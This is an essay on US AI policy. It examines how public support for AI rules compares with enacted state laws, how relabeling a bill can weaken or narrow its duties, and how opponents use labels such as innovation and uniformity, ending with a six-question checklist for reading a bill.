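Large majorities of Americans say they want AI rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of respondents to a Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters when pollsters described the tradeoff as falling behind China.

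Many of the same people accept the case for competitiveness. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for AI dominance. Advocates may therefore not need to choose between calling for U.S. leadership in AI and calling for rules.

Legislators have enacted much less than these polls suggest. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, counts 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025. Only 33, or 12 percent, specifically regulated developers or deployers. Many of the others funded research or training, or dealt with deepfakes.

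Legislators can also agree on a reason to worry about AI without agreeing to impose legal duties. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022. In their survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, but 67 percent of Democrats and only 38 percent of Republicans favored formal government regulation. Only about 2 percent of the offices they contacted replied, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap on regulation is large.

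Trippenbach and colleagues offer one explanation for the gap between polls and laws. People worry about AI but rank it below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, and when few voters care strongly about a subject, lobbyists and officials have more influence over it. If so, a label that gets a small group of voters to call their legislators helps a policy more than one that adds a few points to its 70 percent support. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about jobs and children could also create demand for laws against more severe risks, but they haven't tested this, and legislators might respond only with a law about children.

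### What a convenient label can cost

Idaho is the clearest example of legislators weakening a duty when its justification changed. In 2019 they considered a bill on pretrial risk assessments, which are scores that help courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the scores could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that they were unbiased. When other legislators disputed this concern, the Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, began to emphasize transparency, and legislators removed the proof requirement. The amended bill passed unanimously, according to Jacobson and colleagues.

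Defendants benefited from the law, which opened the records behind the scores to public inspection with no exception for trade secrets. But a defendant who suspects bias now has to find someone who can analyze the records, whereas the original bill would have put that burden on the people using the tool.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill. Its members stood to lose business if courts used the tools' scores to release more people without bail. Its director told legislators that transparency was the most important part and that academics could work on racial bias. The insurers needed a law that made the tools harder to use, so they had little reason to defend the part about bias.

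A new label can also narrow which systems a law covers. Suppose advocates want outside testing of all AI that makes important decisions about people, and they call it national-security testing to win votes. Legislators would then have good reason to require testing only for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. That requirement wouldn't cover software that screens tenants, and the government would probably keep some of the test results secret.

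The label can also affect who does the work. British ministers ruled out work on bias when they renamed their AI Safety Institute, so advocates who had relied on it to study discrimination would have needed to find another public body.

Finally, a label can fall out of favor. When Colorado legislators dropped the duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", they also removed every reference to the term, according to CFO Dive. The old label still drew attacks. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out the repealed Colorado law.

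A more popular justification might not protect a rule from repeal. President Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs rested on a national-defense statute and still ended when Trump took office. Repeal seems to depend at least as much on who takes power and how easily they can undo the rule as on how the rule is justified.

### Duties that several camps can defend

The public inventory of federal AI systems has lasted longer than most AI safeguards. Trump created it by executive order in 2020, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and agencies have since published inventories under administrations of both parties. Supporters can describe it as a protection for rights, a check on waste or a way to share useful software between agencies. It also gives outsiders useful information. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep gov't agency AI inventory* notes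 that the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory listed 18 rights-impacting uses of facial recognition.

The inventory probably survived because of the statute as well as its broad appeal. Advocates may gain more by getting a duty moved from an executive order into a statute than by finding a better name for it, although legislators can repeal a statute before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado.

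Some duties have broad appeal because they require little. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers must notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Jacobson and colleagues call agreements like this a possible "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted the notice requirement because it implied that the practice was legitimate, and Democrats because they hoped to add stronger duties later. Representative Mary Flowers, a Democrat, warned that notice alone could give employers cover to use the systems.

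In 2021, Illinois legislators added a requirement that employers report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Some Republicans voted against it, but it passed, so accepting a weak duty in 2019 did not prevent a stronger one. One state is not enough evidence to tell whether the 2019 law made the 2021 requirement easier to pass.

These cases suggest using different strategies for different duties. Testing, inventories and impact assessments have many potential defenders, so advocates can usually justify them with whatever argument wins votes. Notice, explanation and appeal mostly benefit people with little lobbying power. If sponsors give up the rights argument for these duties, they may find that no one else has a reason to defend them. For both groups of duties, putting the important definitions in the binding text is safer. For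 example, the strict definition of human review in Colorado's 2026 law applies no matter how anyone describes the law.

### Labels on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation also choose labels, most often innovation, uniformity and free speech, and the same questions apply to those labels. All three describe real problems. A company that operates nationally has to follow different rules on human review in California and Colorado, and courts have struck down some disclosure laws for violating the First Amendment.

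White House officials have defended federal preemption by pointing to a "patchwork" of state laws. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills. Hayden replies that most bills fail and that the 33 laws regulating AI companies came from only 12 states. This weakens the claim about numbers but doesn't refute the argument for preemption, because one strict law in a state as large as California can affect the whole country. Hayden's institute has its own priorities, including protecting children, and accepts that narrower preemption could be useful.

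Real uniformity requires one national standard, which could be strict. The ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 would have made state rules uniform mainly by leaving a gap in regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, despite its name, would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Readers can't tell from the word "uniform" or a bill's title whether the bill would increase or reduce protection. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16 percent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI entirely, and half wanted states to act until Congress does.

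The innovation label covers very different requests. In comments on Colorado's draft rules, Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply or, failing that, staged deadlines starting with the most important duties, such as human review. The US Chamber of Commerce also wanted the state to publish an estimate of compliance costs. Those requests would change when a duty begins without changing what it requires. The Chamber's request to narrow the test for "material influence" would remove some decisions from the law. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules in the same rulemaking.

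Free speech is a strong argument against a duty that makes a developer change what its model says, but a much weaker one against a duty to let a rejected tenant ask for a human decision, which restricts no one's speech. The argument is also risky for opponents, because a broad ruling that AI output is protected speech could threaten laws that conservatives support, such as the Texas ban on AI that encourages self-harm.

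### A checklist for reading a bill

An invented bill shows how to check what a new label would change. Its sponsors call it a fair hiring act. Employers must hire an outside expert to test their recruitment software for bias every year, notify rejected applicants that they used it, and offer a human review. To win more votes, the sponsors rename it a trustworthy technology act. A reader can compare the two drafts by asking six questions:

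1. **Who is covered?** Employers may drop out, leaving duties only for the companies that develop the software.
2. **What triggers the duty?** A law that applied whenever software influenced a hiring decision may now apply only when software makes the decision alone.
3. **What harm counts?** Unequal rejection rates may give way to technical errors, and a tool can make few errors overall while making most of them about one group.
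4. **What must they do?** An independent test may become a description of the company's own tests.
5. **What can the affected person demand?** Notice and human review may disappear, or survive only "where practicable".
6. **Who enforces it?** A civil rights agency may lose the job to a commerce department that also promotes the industry.
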